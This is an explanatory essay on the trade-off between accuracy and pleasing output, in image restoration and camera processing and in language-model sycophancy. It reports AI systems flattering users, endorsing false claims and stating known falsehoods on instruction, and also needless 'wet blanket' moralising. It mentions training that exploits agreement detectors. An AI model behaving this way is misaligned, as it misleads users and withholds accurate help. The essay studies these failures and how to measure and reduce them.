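In the simplest case, the image is a single pixel that is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the camera recorded nothing. If the restorer always answers c, the squared error is (1 − c)² half the time and (1 + c)² the other half, which averages 1 + c². The best constant answer is therefore 0, with an average error of 1. But no real pixel is 0, so the judge can always tell the restored pixel from a real one.

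If the restorer tosses a coin and answers +1 or −1, its squared error is 0 half the time and 2² = 4 the other half. The average is 2, twice as high as before, but the judge cannot tell the answers from real pixels. The table adds two other methods. Its last column shows a common measure of the gap, the Wasserstein-2 distance, which is the smallest root-mean-square change that would give the restored values the real distribution.

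| Answer | Average squared error | Judge is right | Wasserstein-2 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| +0.5 or −0.5 at random | 1.25 | 100% | 0.5 |
| Always +1 | 2 | 75% | 1.41 |
| +1 or −1 at random | 2 | 50% | 0 |

Always answering +1 gives a plausible value each time, but the answers never include −1, which the judge can use to tell them from real values. In the theorem, perceptual quality is a property of the whole set of outputs. A restorer that gave every patient the same healthy-looking scan would therefore score poorly, although each scan would look normal on its own.

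For squared error and this distance there is an exact formula, which Freirich and colleagues derived in 2021 and *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) restates:

D(P) = D* + (max{P* − P, 0})²

D* is the lowest possible error, and P* is the gap at that error. Both are 1 for the missing pixel, so closing half the gap adds 0.25 to the error and closing all of it adds 1, as in the table. P*² is at most D*, because changing each restored image back into its own original is one way to produce the real distribution, and the average squared change is then D*. Perfect realism therefore needs at most double the lowest possible squared error, and the missing pixel is the worst case.

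Perfect realism adds less error when the recording contains more information. Suppose brightness follows a bell curve and the recording adds random noise. According to the formula, perfect realism increases the error by 17 per cent if the noise is as large as the natural variation in brightness, and by 52 per cent if the noise is three times as large.

### Realism and liking

Realism in this theorem means statistical likeness to real images, and neither the definition nor the proof depends on what viewers prefer. Preferred colour reproduction does badly on both accuracy and realism. If a camera makes every lawn greener than it was, each picture is further from its scene, and the pictures as a group differ statistically from real images of lawns. The theorem therefore cannot explain why people like strong colours.

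Experiments are needed to show how well the statistical measure matches human opinion. Blau, Mechrez and colleagues (2018) ran an image restoration contest that included human ratings. Entrants achieved considerably better perceptual quality than methods built to minimise error, with only slightly more error, as expected at the steep end of the curve. Most of the other quality measures the organisers tested had either no correlation or a negative correlation with the human ratings.

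Blau and Michaeli (2019) extended the trade-off to compression, where higher perceptual quality generally requires more data or more error relative to the original. Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019), in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, added the error rate of a program that classifies the restored images. They proved that a restorer cannot always minimise error relative to the original, unrealistic appearance and wrong classifications together. A restored image can therefore look real but be harder to identify correctly.

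### Invented detail in medical scans

Suppose 2 per cent of patients have a small spot that a scanner cannot record at all. To minimise squared error, a restorer would give every patient a spot at 2 per cent of full strength. To match real scans, it would have to draw a full-strength spot in a random 2 per cent of patients. Among 10,000 patients, 200 have a spot and the restorer draws 200, but on average only 4 patients are in both groups. That leaves 196 false spots and 196 missing ones.

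Real restoration methods produce both kinds of error. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) tests a way to find them in CT scans by comparing small patches of a restored scan with the same patches in a scan made from better data. In one scan, a neural network that sharpens images had added a false spot resembling plaque and shown some fatty tissue as air. Radiologists are trained to look for even small amounts of air, so this mistake could affect a diagnosis. Another area the method flagged seems to have been a false alarm. In a separate test on scans made from too few X-ray views, a medical officer helped confirm and label the invented details.

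The comparison requires a better scan of the same patient, which a hospital would not normally have. Careful inspection is a poor substitute. In *HalluGen* (2025), researchers planted false details in restored medical images and mixed these images with ordinary restorations. Two experts tried to tell them apart and were right 50.5 per cent of the time, about the same as guessing. Within the altered areas, the overlap between the tissue regions shown and the correct ones fell by half, yet a standard score for statistical realism was about the same as for the ordinary restorations.

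Checking the restored image against the original recording can fail too. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) describes a way to add or remove a detail in a realistic image while leaving the simulated recording almost unchanged. The restoration model then produces nearly the same image in both cases. If the detail was there, the restored image shows healthy tissue in its place. No amount of training on that kind of recording can enable the model to distinguish the two cases, so the remedy has to be a better recording or a warning about what this one cannot show.

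### The analogy with a confident guess

A language model asked for the birth date of an obscure person may have as little to go on as the restorer of the missing pixel. A specific date looks more like the answers in ordinary text than a vague one does, but it will usually be wrong. This is only an analogy, as there is no agreed measure of how far one answer is from another. The cases also differ because no real pixel is 0, whereas "I don't know" is an ordinary sentence, so a model can give that answer without sounding unnatural.

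The result also depends on how one counts errors. If +1 and −1 are equally likely, the restorer minimises squared error by answering 0, halfway between them. If every wrong value counts the same, 0 is always wrong, while a random +1 or −1 is wrong half the time, which is the lowest error rate possible, so realism does not reduce accuracy. It does when one value is more likely. If the pixel is +1 in 60 per cent of cases, always answering +1 is wrong 40 per cent of the time, while guessing in realistic proportions is wrong 48 per cent of the time. For questions with a single right answer, such as a date, this way of counting is more natural than squared error, and a test that marks "I don't know" as wrong never scores it above a guess.

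## Deciding how far a released language model should follow user preference

A lamp maker can check a design against published limits before selling it, but no agreed limits exist for how far a language model may follow its users' preferences. Each developer must rely on its own tests and judgement. The best-documented case of that judgement going wrong is a 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT.

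### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released the update to ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Within days, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed this behaviour to a focus on short-term feedback and called the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous". A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May.

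After supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, covering whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

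An invented example shows how this can happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. Suppose a correction scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while a flattering reply scores 0.7 and 0.9. If feedback counts for 30 per cent of the total, the correction scores higher overall, by 0.82 to 0.76. At 50 per cent, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.70. OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights or results for versions with one change left out, and the company calls its explanation an early assessment.

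Before the release, OpenAI tested the model with fixed sets of questions, safety checks and a trial with a small number of users. The test results generally looked good, and the people in the trial seemed to like the model. The trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between answers and patterns of use. But OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-ups, so the trial was likely to go well even if the answers had become less accurate.

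The only warning came from staff who talk to each new model before release. Some of them felt that its behaviour was slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so it could not check their suspicion. It relied on the good figures rather than the staff's vague unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

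By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression and the user trial looks good. It also added sycophancy tests, planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback, and promised to announce even subtle updates. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced further tests for emotional reliance on the model. The promise to block releases addresses the mistake most directly, but OpenAI did not say how much sycophancy would be enough to block one.

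### Users who wanted the old model back

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 for most users on 7 August 2025, and protests began within hours. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes someone who said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. OpenAI brought the model back within days. OpenAI (2026) explains that some paying subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's style and warmth.

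In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts that used the hashtag #Keep4o during nine days that August. About 27 per cent expressed emotional attachment to the model and 13 per cent dependence on it for work; some expressed both. Complaints about losing the choice of model were more likely than other posts to mention users' rights. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so a few committed people may have shaped the results.

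The dispute lasted for months. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts up to March 2026 and found that people also doubted whether newer models were adequate replacements. In September 2025, OpenAI confirmed that it might switch a sensitive or emotional conversation to a different model, regardless of which one the user had chosen. This let the company treat risky conversations more cautiously, but it also took away some of the choice users were demanding.

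OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice, when only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. OpenAI does not give the total behind that percentage, but 0.1 per cent of the previous spring's 500 million weekly users would be 500,000 people. Small (2026) reports that more than 21,000 people signed a petition to save the model, and that several wrongful-death lawsuits against the company mention GPT-4o.

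The protesters were not defending the April update, which OpenAI had already withdrawn, and they are a poor sample of all users. Their posts are good evidence that some people valued the model for reasons an accuracy test would miss, but not that its answers were sound.

### Training less hard on preference

A developer who wants to please users without misleading them can intervene at several points in training. The simplest change is to optimise less strongly, by penalising departures from the starting model more heavily or by stopping sooner. Training amplifies whatever the reward favours, so weaker optimisation gives a small bias less chance to grow. This approach also does not require anyone to label claims as true or false.

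However, gentler training also teaches the model less of what the reward gets right. Shapira and colleagues found that reward models scored agreement with a false claim higher than correction on about 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, and lower on the rest. The table uses the reweighting formula from the section on training to show what could happen if the share were 35 per cent. In this example, the starting model agrees with 40 per cent of false claims, and the higher-scoring kind of reply always scores 0.5 more than the other.

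| | Share of prompts | Agreement at the start | Strength 1 | Strength 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward favours agreement | 35% | 40% | 52% | 83% |
| Reward favours correction | 65% | 40% | 29% | 8% |
| All prompts | 100% | 40% | 37% | 34% |

Training at strength 4 gives a slightly better average than training at strength 1, but on a third of the prompts the model ends up endorsing most of the false claims it is given. Lowering the strength to 1 makes its answers to those prompts much safer. Whether the lower strength is better depends on what the prompts are about.

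### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted change. When a prompt contains a false claim, training uses a corrected reward:

r_corrected(y) = r(y) − λ A(y)

A(y) is 1 if the answer endorses the claim and 0 if it does not. The size of the penalty, λ, is:

λ = max{0, (1/β) ln(M₁/M₀)}

As before, β is the optimisation strength, and M₁ and M₀ are the averages of exp(βr) among agreeing and correcting replies. If every agreeing reply scores r = 1 and every correcting reply scores r = 0.5, the penalty λ is 0.5 for any β. This cancels the advantage of agreeing replies, so a model that agreed 40 per cent of the time before training still does so afterwards.

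The right penalty can also depend on the strength. In the earlier example with a few excellent corrections, it is about 0.83 at a strength of 1 but zero at a strength of 3, because at that strength the corrections already make agreement less common.

Shapira and colleagues prove that this penalty produces the model closest to the one ordinary preference tuning would have given, among all models that agree with the false claim no more often than the starting model. They measure closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty lowers the reward of every agreeing reply by the same amount, so it changes how often the model agrees without changing the relative probabilities of any two replies that correct the claim.

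The proof assumes that training reaches the mathematical optimum, that the developer knows which prompts contain false claims, and that a reliable detector can identify answers that endorse those claims. The last two assumptions are hard to satisfy because users often imply a belief without stating it, and an answer can support that belief by omission. If the detector makes systematic mistakes, the model may learn to exploit them during training.

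A further limitation is that the penalty only stops agreement from rising. Yang and colleagues found that much of the sycophancy in their models was present before preference tuning, so this method would leave it there. A developer could reduce it with a larger penalty, but that would no longer be the smallest correction.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues derive a version with one λ for all false claims, which prevents average agreement from rising. In the table above, the average falls from 40 to 34 per cent at a strength of 4, so this version would apply no penalty, even though agreement on a third of the prompts doubles.

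Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) had already tested a similar one in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, using a simple classifier that detects agreement from a network's internal activity. Subtracting the classifier's output from the reward reduced sycophantic feedback when they used the reward to pick the best of several answers. They did not train a model on the corrected reward. Doing so would have given the model more opportunity to exploit the classifier.

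OpenAI later used a related method on a commercial model, GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its safety report, describes how the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model and 0.040 for its reasoning version. In early trials, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common in answers to free users and 75 per cent less common in answers to paying users.

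Those are large reductions, and the trials with real users make them more convincing. But OpenAI changed much else between the two models, so the new reward may explain only part of the reductions. The report's sycophancy figures also don't show how often GPT-5 contradicted users who were right.

### Changing the preference data

Developers can also change the pairs of answers that a model learns from. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend sorting the pairs by subject, by whether the user's claim is valid and by how open the user is to disagreement, then reweighting the groups in which raters reward agreement with false claims. They did not test this by training a model on reweighted data.

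Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, built new pairs of preferred and rejected answers for personal advice, where there is often no correct answer. In one of their examples, a busy researcher asks whether it is all right to let an AI write their reviews of conference papers. The model lists others with a stake, such as the papers' authors and the conference organiser. It then writes several replies and judges whether each would be acceptable to the user and to each of these people. A reply that everyone accepts becomes the preferred answer, and one that anybody vetoes becomes the rejected answer.

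| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsed a user's stated intention to cause harm | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Sided with a user whom a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| Cleared both people when each told their side of a conflict | 62.9% | 26.6% |
| Difference from human advisers in how often they endorsed the user's actions | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |

The method needs no human labels, and pairs made with an 8-billion-parameter model also reduced sycophancy in a 32-billion-parameter model. However, the researchers trained a separate model for each test on prompts of the same kind, so a single general-purpose model might improve less. The first and last rows also leave out neutral replies, so a model that endorses 20 users, criticises 20 and stays neutral towards 60 has an endorsement rate of 50 per cent. Training also caused some models to answer as if they were one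 of the other people and describe their own hurt feelings, but an extra round of training corrected this.

### Better example answers

Yang and colleagues argue that developers should deal with sycophancy when they choose the data for pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. If a model rarely endorses false claims after these stages, later training has less to amplify.

Papadatos and Freedman describe an early test in which Wei and colleagues added users' opinions to survey questions about language technology and paired the questions with correct answers that did not depend on those opinions. Fine-tuning four models on these examples reduced sycophancy on questions of the same type by a modest 20 per cent on average. Training on good examples also does not stop later training from making a model more sycophantic, since some of the models that Yang and colleagues tested became considerably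 more sycophantic after supervised fine-tuning.

### What warmth costs

Accurate example answers can also do harm. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations warmer in tone without changing their content. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies and compared them with the original models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

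The warm models' error rate rose on all four tests, by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The increase also depended on what else the user had written.

| The user's message | Extra errors by the warm models, in points |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question with admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
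| Question with an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Question with a wrong answer suggested by the user | 11.0 |
| Question with an emotion and a wrong answer | 12.1 |

Most of the 11-point difference with wrong suggestions is a general loss of accuracy. In a separate estimate, the difference is 6.8 points when the user expresses neither a belief nor an emotion, so sycophancy in the narrow sense of deferring to the user's answer accounts for only about 4 of the 11 points.

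Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Three models they trained on cold, concise versions of the same replies did about as well as the original models or better. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Simply telling a model to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect. GPT-4o may not always have preserved the content when it rewrote the replies, since the researchers compared only 50 of the rewrites with the original replies.

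Four of the five warm models scored about as well as before on standard tests of broad knowledge, and all five did on mathematics. A developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem, much as OpenAI's standard tests did not detect the sycophancy in its April update.

These results also suggest that Kodak's two steps, an accurate estimate followed by a pleasing adjustment, may be hard to apply to language models. Ibrahim and colleagues kept facts and tone apart when they prepared the training data, but the models still became less accurate when they learned the new tone. To keep the steps apart, a model may have to settle the substance of each answer before changing the wording, with a check that the facts have not changed. The researchers suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, but have not tested this.

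### What a user profile adds

A model can become more sycophantic after release without further training. Many chatbots store information about a user and add it to later conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the effect on 14 models with 3,298 messages, each written to elicit unwarranted agreement with a particular fictional user. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 percentage points.

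The rate rose in every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference, so extra text alone was not the cause. A long conversation with personal content but no profile added between 1.7 and 2.6 points. A similarly long exchange about science and mathematics lowered the rate by 1.5 points, and when such an exchange came between the profile and the message, the combined increase was only 2.4 points.

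The models were no more careful when more was at stake, as the profile added 7.0 points for high-stakes claims and 6.9 for medium-stakes ones. Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34 per cent of users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14 per cent of those who seemed open to it.

Because the users were fictional and the messages were deliberately tempting, the figures don't show how often this happens in practice. They are still a good reason to test a model with its memory switched on. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest summarising profiles differently, or leaving them out when a task calls for correction. Leaving out a whole profile could be dangerous if it mentions, say, a penicillin allergy. A better design might pass on such facts but hold back the user's opinions.

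### When agreement and warmth are right

A model that contradicted everyone would get a perfect score on a test that counted only agreement with false claims. Most things people tell a chatbot may well be true, so a small increase in needless disagreement can outweigh a large fall in sycophancy. Suppose users make 800 true claims and 200 false ones. A model that agrees with 30 per cent of the false claims and disputes 2 per cent of the true ones makes 76 errors (60 + 16). After training against sycophancy, it agrees with 10 per cent of the false claims but disputes 10 per cent of the true ones, and makes 100 errors (20 + 80).

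Wrongly agreeing with a user and wrongly contradicting one may not be equally harmful. Wrongly telling someone that their medicine is safe is usually worse than wrongly questioning their memory of a film. But needless contradiction can also do harm, for example by persuading someone to doubt a correct diagnosis. Bhattacharjee and colleagues record inappropriate pushback separately, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measure how often a model blames users whom the Reddit forum had cleared. A release test needs to measure needless contradiction as well as sycophancy.

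The reaction to the loss of GPT-4o showed that warmth also has value apart from whether an answer is correct. When OpenAI retired the model, it said it was addressing "overly cautious or preachy responses" in its successors. It later adjusted the tone of GPT-5.3 Instant in response to user feedback, and according to its *Model Release Notes*, benchmarks don't always reveal such problems. Developers therefore need user feedback, which can also help them find errors, since a thumbs-down often means that something went wrong.

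### A release rule

A developer can use that feedback safely by scoring correctness and liking separately. In a weighted total, a high enough liking score can offset any number of errors. The developer could instead set a minimum correctness score and choose the model users like most among those that meet it, much as the preference levels for lamps include a minimum for fidelity.

In this invented example, a developer tests five candidate models on general knowledge, work and health, with 1,500 questions per subject. In every test conversation, the user either suggests a wrong answer or objects to a correct one. Some users also sound upset, and some have a stored profile. Each candidate's average weights the three subjects at 60, 30 and 10 per cent respectively, to match how often people ask about them. A separate test measures how often the model disputes valid claims, and a user trial compares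 each candidate with the current model.

| Candidate | Correct on general knowledge | Correct on work | Correct on health | Weighted average | Valid claims disputed | Preferred to current model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 94% | 93% | 93% | 93.6% | 3% | 51% |
| B | 96% | 95% | 78% | 93.9% | 2% | 58% |
| C | 93% | 92% | 92% | 92.6% | 4% | 55% |
| D | 86% | 88% | 85% | 86.5% | 2% | 61% |
| E | 98% | 97% | 96% | 97.5% | 14% | 47% |

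The rule requires a model to give at least 90 per cent correct answers on every subject and to dispute no more than 5 per cent of valid claims. D is the most popular but fails on all three subjects. E is the most accurate under pressure but disputes too many valid claims. B fails on health. A and C pass, and the developer releases C because users prefer it to A.

If the rule had used only the average, the developer would have released B, which scores higher overall than A or C and is also better liked. Health makes up a tenth of the total, so a fall of 14 points there lowers the average by only 1.4 points, and B's gains on the other subjects raise it by more than that. If users brought the model a million mistaken beliefs about health each week, B would go along with about 220,000 of them and C with about 80,000.

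Even 80,000 may be too many, so the developer might set a higher minimum for health, or for narrower subjects such as drug doses. The minimum should depend on how much harm an error can do, unlike the lighting industry's old requirement of 80, which reflected what lamps could achieve at the time.

Each subject also needs enough questions. With 1,500, the margin of error on C's 92 per cent for health is about 1.4 points either way, so C is very probably above the minimum. If health had made up only 100 questions in a mixed test, the margin would have been about 5 points, and C could easily have been below the minimum. The developer should keep the questions out of training, or the candidates may learn the answers without becoming more reliable on other questions.

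A rule like this would not have caught the GPT-4o problem unless someone had thought to include a test for sycophancy. The developer should therefore give some weight to testers' unease even when the model passes every test. If several experienced testers think a model is slightly off, the developer can delay the release, find out what is bothering them and write a test for it. If no candidate passes, the developer keeps the current model in place while the work continues.

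## Telling people that an image or an answer was adjusted to please

People who look at a photograph or read a chatbot's answer usually see only the finished version. To judge it, they need to know whether anyone adjusted it to suit viewers or users, by how much, and whether the unadjusted version still exists. Photography has several ways to share this information, and they reach different people.

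| Practice | Who learns about the adjustment | Can anyone recover the original? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw files | The photographer | Yes, as far as the sensor recorded it |
| Named picture modes | The photographer, from a name such as Vivid | Not from the finished picture alone |
| Scene-referred and output-referred labels | Engineers and software | Only with the rendering formula, if it is reversible |
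| News agencies' editing rules | Editors, and readers in general terms | Editors can ask for the camera's file |
| Journals' rules for figures | Editors, and readers through captions | Editors can ask for the original data |
| Content credentials | Anyone who opens the record | Usually not |

### Raw files and picture modes

A raw file contains a camera sensor's readings before software turns them into a picture. Most sensors measure only red, green or blue light at each point, so the software has to estimate the other two values, correct for the colour of the lighting, and choose the contrast and final colours. A camera that saves only a JPEG, the usual compressed format, processes the readings and then discards them. A photographer with the raw file can redo the processing years later. However, the sensor adds noise and can't record very bright areas, and some phones merge several frames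 before saving a raw file.

The international standard ISO 22028-1 distinguishes scene-referred image data, which estimate the colours in front of the camera, from output-referred data, which have already been rendered for a particular kind of display or print and particular viewing conditions. Most pictures on the web use sRGB, an output-referred encoding. The distinction resembles the one in Kodak's two-step design, but the output-referred label does not record how much of the rendering was for taste, so an output-referred picture of a lawn could have a chroma ratio of 1.0 or 1.4.

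Camera makers give their renderings names instead of numbers. Canon's Picture Styles include Standard, Landscape, Neutral and Faithful, and Nikon's similar list includes Vivid. Canon defines Faithful as matching the subject's measured colours under light of about 5200 K, close to daylight. Neutral is a subdued rendering for people who plan to edit the picture later, although its name sounds just as accurate. The camera normally records the mode's name in the file's metadata, which few viewers open and many websites delete.

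### Rules for news and scientific pictures

The Associated Press lets photographers crop a picture, lighten or darken parts of it, and make modest corrections to tone and colour. It forbids them to add or remove anything, or to change the colours so much that the scene looks substantially different. In 2014 the agency stopped working with Narciso Contreras, a Pulitzer Prize winner, because he had removed a colleague's video camera from the corner of a photograph of a Syrian fighter. An editor who has the original file can easily check whether something was removed, but the colour rule is harder to apply because the agency does not define "substantially" with a measure such as a chroma ratio or a colour difference.

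In 2015 Reuters told its freelancers to send only pictures that the camera had saved as JPEGs, not ones they had processed from raw files. This saved time and left photographers less room to exaggerate. But a camera's JPEG already contains the manufacturer's preferred colours, so the rule left choices about how colours should look to the camera maker instead of the photographer.

Scientific journals have stricter rules because readers use the pictures as evidence. The *Journal of Cell Biology* set an influential example in the early 2000s. Authors may adjust brightness, contrast or colour balance only across the whole image, and the adjustment must not hide anything in the original. They may not enhance, move or remove individual features. They must disclose in the caption any non-linear adjustment, such as a curve that brightens dark areas more than light ones. This is the only practice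 in the table that normally puts the disclosure beside the picture.

### Signed records of a picture's history

Content credentials are a newer form of disclosure. A camera or editing program attaches a record of how it made or changed a picture and signs the record with a cryptographic key, so software can detect later tampering. Leica released the first camera with this feature in 2023. In 2025, Google's Pixel 10 began attaching credentials to every picture from its camera app, while Samsung's Galaxy S25 attached them to pictures edited with its AI tools.

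A signature's reliability depends on the device that makes it. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its service and revoked its certificates after a photographer showed that one of its cameras would sign a picture it had not taken. Many websites also remove the record when someone uploads a picture.

Even a perfect record of an image's origin would not show whether its colours were adjusted to please. A camera can strengthen the green of a lawn as part of its ordinary processing and then accurately sign the result as a photograph. The viewer learns which device took the picture and perhaps which tools changed it afterwards, but not how green the lawn was.

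### The dispute over Samsung's moon

A dispute in 2023 showed how much a camera's ordinary processing can include. *A Noise Free Moon* (Treccani, 2024) describes a Samsung advertisement for the Galaxy S23 Ultra that showed a highly detailed picture of the moon, followed by the words "epic nights are coming". Phones usually photograph the moon badly, and 9to5Google points out that Samsung often used detailed pictures of the moon to promote its zoom.

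A Reddit user called ibreakphotos tested where the detail came from. According to HotHardware's *Are Samsung’s Space Zoom Moon Shots Fake?*, the user downloaded a picture of the moon, reduced its resolution, blurred it, and photographed it with the phone at extreme zoom. PetaPixel's *Samsung Accused of Faking Zoomed Photos of the Moon with AI* (2023) adds that the blurred picture was on a computer screen. The phone therefore had nothing sharper to photograph, yet it produced a sharp moon.

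A blurred picture can still contain some hidden detail, so the strength of this test depends on how much the blur destroyed. The tester used a Gaussian blur, which replaces each point with an average of its surroundings, weighted by a bell curve. If the curve's standard deviation is σ, the contrast of a pattern that repeats every d pixels is multiplied by:

exp(−2π²σ²/d²)

A pattern that repeats every 4σ keeps 29 per cent of its contrast, and sharpening could restore much of the rest. One that repeats every 2σ keeps only 0.7 per cent. If light and dark parts of a crater at that scale differed by 20 per cent of the screen's range before blurring, they would differ by 0.14 per cent afterwards. An ordinary screen has 256 levels, about 0.4 per cent apart, so rounding would erase most of the remaining difference. Merging ten frames can reduce random noise by a factor of about three, but it can't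 recover detail that was missing from the screen.

BGR described a follow-up test in which someone photographed a picture with two moons in it, and the phone enhanced only one. This is better evidence than the original test, because general sharpening should have affected both moons. The result suggests that the extra detail depended on whether the software had recognised a moon.

Laptop Mag's *Are the Samsung Galaxy S23 Ultra's incredible Moon shots fake?* reports that its reviewer and more than half a dozen colleagues could not reproduce the sharp moon from the same blurred picture. At best, their photographs were slightly clearer than the original. Tom's Guide also got a fuzzy moon, and IBTimes UK's *Samsung Galaxy S23 Ultra accused of capturing fake moon photos* suggests that the phones may have had different software versions. These failures do not refute the Reddit tests, because the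 feature works only when the phone recognises a moon. A reviewer could therefore have tested a phone, found nothing and wrongly cleared it.

### Samsung's explanation and what buyers knew

Samsung (2023) responded by describing the process. At 25 times zoom or more, the phone combines over ten pictures to reduce noise. A feature called Scene Optimizer finds the moon using a neural network trained on pictures of its various phases. The phone adjusts the brightness, which can make an early evening sky look darker than it was. After merging the frames, a second AI process removes the remaining noise and enhances the details.

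Samsung denied that it applied "any image overlaying to the photo", in a statement quoted by TechRadar's *Samsung denies that its S23 Ultra Space Zoom moon photos are fake*. That may well be true. A neural network doesn't need to paste in a stored picture, because it can learn what craters look like from its training pictures and generate similar ones. Samsung therefore denied one way of adding detail, but not the one that the tests suggested.

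Samsung had not kept the feature entirely secret. BusinessGhana's *Samsung responds to fake Moon controversy* reports that the English explanation seems to be a lightly edited translation of a Korean article from the year before. In 2021, the magazine *Input* had also written about the role of AI. But a buyer who saw only the advertisement would reasonably have credited the lens. According to The Citizen, the tester called the marketing "deceptive". Digital Camera World's *Are Samsung phones faking the images they capture of the moon?* blamed overzealous processing and a vague explanation rather than bad intentions.

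Users could turn Scene Optimizer off, and in 2024 Samsung had a support page that explained the use of AI in moon pictures. The switch helps only people who already know about the feature, and it affects only future pictures. The support page does not show how much of the detail in a particular photograph came from the sensor.

### Adjusting detail and adding it

Samsung's process both adjusted what the camera had recorded and added to it. Merging frames and darkening the sky both give a result that still depends on the light that reached the sensor, although darkening the sky makes the picture less accurate. If the phone produces craters from a blurred disc, however, their fine detail comes mostly from other pictures used to train the software.

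One way to tell adjusted content from added content is to ask whether the output would have changed if the scene had been different. A blue filter over a landscape makes every sky bluer, but a cloudy sky and a clear one still look different. An enhanced moon might show the same small crater whether or not the crater was visible that night. By this test, adding content differs from adjusting it in where the information came from, and doesn't always change the image's appearance more.

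Added detail may be correct. The moon always turns nearly the same face to the Earth, so a network trained on good pictures can guess its craters well. An enhanced photograph could resemble the real moon more closely than a blurry, unenhanced one. It would still be poor evidence of anything unusual about the moon that night, such as a new crater. A restored medical scan can have the same weakness, and patients differ from one another far more than the moon changes from night to night.

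When a user asks a model to summarise a document, that document might be the equivalent of the sensor's reading. Describing its findings more warmly is an adjustment, while including a reassuring finding that isn't in it is an addition. Sycophancy can involve either. A model that calls a weak essay "promising" may be exaggerating a real quality, but one that invents a study to support the user's theory is adding false evidence. An editor can check for additions by comparing the summary with the document, but can't easily tell them from adjustments without it.

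### What developers report about sycophancy

AI developers make their main disclosures in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model with different safeguards, defines sycophancy as "unprompted excessive praise, agreement, or contrition". To measure it, the company had another model conduct about 4,100 investigations based on about 2,100 scenarios, and a judge model scored each investigation for several dozen traits. Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic overall than earlier models.

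The score is hard to interpret on its own. The judge scores nearly every conversation for every trait, even when the subject gives the model little opportunity to show it, so Anthropic advises using the scores mainly to compare models. If a score of 1 means no sycophancy and 5 per cent of the scenarios invite it, a model that scores 5 in those scenarios and 1 in the rest averages 1.2. A model that scores 9 instead of 5 averages only 1.4. A user whose conversations resemble the 5 per cent would notice a much larger difference than the averages suggest.

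Alongside this improvement, Anthropic reports that the new model was less warm than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and more often a "wet blanket", meaning discouraging, dismissive or moralising. In June 2026, Anthropic had reported a similar pattern for Claude Sonnet 5, with markedly less sycophancy but slightly more of this behaviour. Publishing both figures helps readers see whether a developer has replaced flattery with needless criticism, but neither measures how often the model disputes a true claim.

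Under pressure, Mythos 5.1 was also less honest than recent Claude models. When a system prompt told it to assert something it knew to be false, it complied more often than they did if it judged the falsehood fairly harmless. The sycophancy score may miss such cases because it covers only unprompted behaviour. People using a company's chatbot usually can't see the system prompt, so they can't tell whether the model or the company chose a comforting falsehood.

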